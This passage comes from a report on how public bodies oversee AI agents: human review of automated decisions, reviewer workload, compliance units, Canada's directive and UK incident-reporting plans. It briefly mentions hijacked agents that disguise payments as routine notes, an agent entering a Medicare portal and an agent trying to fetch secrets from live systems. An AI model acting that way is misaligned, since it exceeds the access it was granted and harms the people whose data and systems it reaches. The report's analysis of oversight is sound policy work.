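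Neither the joint guidance nor Canada's guide gives a figure for how many errors reviewers catch in practice. Some evidence suggests that human involvement can be nominal. The UK's data protection regulator found that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A public body with trained caseworkers may do better than these employers.

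Some regulators have tried to stop officials from approving automated decisions as a formality. UK data protection law, in the section *Automated individual decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). To meet that standard, an official in the benefits office would have to open the lease and perhaps the rest of the file, which would often take more than two minutes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, has also published a report on flawed assumptions about human oversight, summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes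 Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

It therefore makes more sense to require approval for fewer things and check them properly. If 4% of the Pentagon's sessions would change a record or send something outside, reviewers would have 1,000 to check a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 167 hours a day, a fifth of the time needed to approve everything. This only works if ordinary software picks out those sessions, because a hijacked agent could describe a payment as a routine note.

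The Government of Canada advises departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue. It also suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand and compare the results. This would reveal mistakes that reviewers had approved and keep the experts in practice.

Workload was also at issue in October 2026, when two US officials disagreed about whether a human should always be involved. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insisted on it, while Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture wanted the tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", according to MeriTalk.

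Part of the disagreement may come from the different work their agencies do. If a customs AI agent wrongly flagged a traveller, a report the next morning would be too late for the flight, but it would be enough if an agricultural agency's agent had misfiled some emails. Rojas's approach also still needs people to read the reports. Felipe Fernandez, of the security company Fortinet Federal, argued that the controls should be outside the model: "You can't expect the model to protect itself." His company sells such controls, but the hijacking tests support his point.

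### Oversight that ends at approval

In a 2025 study, Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipality. They found separate compliance units and occasional approvals, which are poorly suited to supervising an agent over months of use.

The compliance units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and often had the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted them at particular moments, such as when a project started, used a new kind of data or moved beyond a first trial. After a system was approved, the organisations generally did not treat oversight as a continuing task. This is fine for an online form, which works the same way from year to year, but an agent's behaviour can change when the supplier updates the model, and there may be no event that prompts anyone to call the data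 protection officer.

Relations with the compliance units were often adversarial, and some officials narrowed their projects before consulting them. Well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, and just one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. If German agencies are typical, many public bodies will read voluntary guidance on agents but change little until a law requires it.

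Schmitz and colleagues conclude that staff who work with an agent should do much of the daily oversight, with central coordination and some central checks. They are best placed to notice an unusual rent figure or a missing document. But the officials said that staff outside the digital units were very busy, often lacked digital skills and saw new oversight duties as a burden. An office that gives caseworkers this job without reducing their caseload will probably get little oversight.

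Six interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and German administration has its own traditions, so the findings may not apply in other countries. The researchers recruited all six officials through a course on AI in the public sector. People who take such a course probably know more about AI than most of their colleagues, so the average office may be less prepared than theirs.

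### Whether agencies follow the rules

Published audits of how public bodies supervise agents are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from older rules, such as Canada's directive. Before the directive's 2023 revision, The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported that only two systems had been through the required assessment, and that departments had completed no more in the following months. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* refers to more than 300 federal AI projects in 2019–20. Most of these may have fallen outside the directive because they were too old or did not affect decisions about people, but two assessments is still suspiciously few.

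Journalists could count the assessments because departments have to publish them. If the rule had required only internal documents, the problem would have stayed hidden. The internal review that The Logic described also criticised the directive as too narrow, and the government has since extended the directive to decisions about federal employees.

An inventory of AI uses can look complete and still contain little information about agents, because one listed use can cover many of them. At GSA, a senior official oversees the inventory and a committee handles requests for new uses, according to GSA's governance page of October 2026. The Pentagon's half a million agents could all fit under one entry for a tool that lets staff build assistants. An auditor who found that entry would learn that the agents exist, but not which of them can open medical files.

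### Low-risk tasks and the agents governments already have

Governments, including those whose agencies wrote the joint guidance, already use agents for tasks that are hard to call low-risk and non-sensitive. Staff at the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had built more than 100,000 agents by the time the NSA announced the guidance. Many of these only draft notes, but some presumably handle sensitive unclassified information.

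Canada's cyber security centre also helped write the guidance. Yet Canada's guide for employees gives as one opportunity an agentic system that reviews incoming applications, checks whether they are complete and makes recommendations to officials. Applications to a government often include details of people's income, health or family circumstances, so this task would usually count as sensitive.

The New Orleans 911 agent is harder to classify. It has almost no permissions, which suggests low risk, but the caller may be injured. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not say which tasks count as low-risk.

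The guidance also recommends safeguards for "high stakes actions", which no organisation would need if it followed the main advice. They were probably included because many organisations were expected to go further. That is realistic, but a benefits office could read the guidance either as a reason not to use agents for claims or as a list of precautions for doing so. Canada's rule that a person should confirm most actions that change something is easier to apply, because officials can usually tell whether an action changes a record. They could argue at length about whether a task is low-risk.

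### British plans for incidents involving agents

The UK has mostly relied on advice too. In August 2026 its National Cyber Security Centre recommended tight access controls, human oversight, logging and an emergency shutdown for agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. After OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the government also began planning for incidents.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech on 12 October that a similar breach in the UK was "likely, if not inevitable" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The government believes a serious incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than its existing emergency arrangements can handle (Qazinform, *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*). The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and a government department will develop ways to contain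 such an incident (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

The legal part of the plan is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In March, before the agent incidents, Narayan told parliament that the bill would make providers of essential services report more kinds of harmful cyber incident, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed the amendment, which covers AI incidents, on 19 October and left the details to later regulations. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was still in parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

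The new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard objects in an opinion piece, *Cyber security*, that "you can't lose oversight you never had". One of HelmGuard's agents tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and the company's defences stopped it. A company in that position would not have to report the attempt, because no incident followed. When a member of parliament asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to reply in writing.

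Near misses are the most useful events to collect because they show what an agent will try before anyone gets hurt. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) notes that the government said in October it would look at how to identify and report them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, complained to ITPro that the plans had no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers. She also warned that any reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services. In Australia, the planned duty would fall on the companies that make the most advanced models.

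The British bill focuses on essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so it would probably apply more readily to an agent in a hospital than to one in a benefits office. But in late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, as a reason to strengthen the country's defences, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also wants an international agreement under which AI developers report incidents quickly. Such an agreement could help a public body learn that someone else's agent had entered its systems, but it would not require the body to disclose what its own agent had done.
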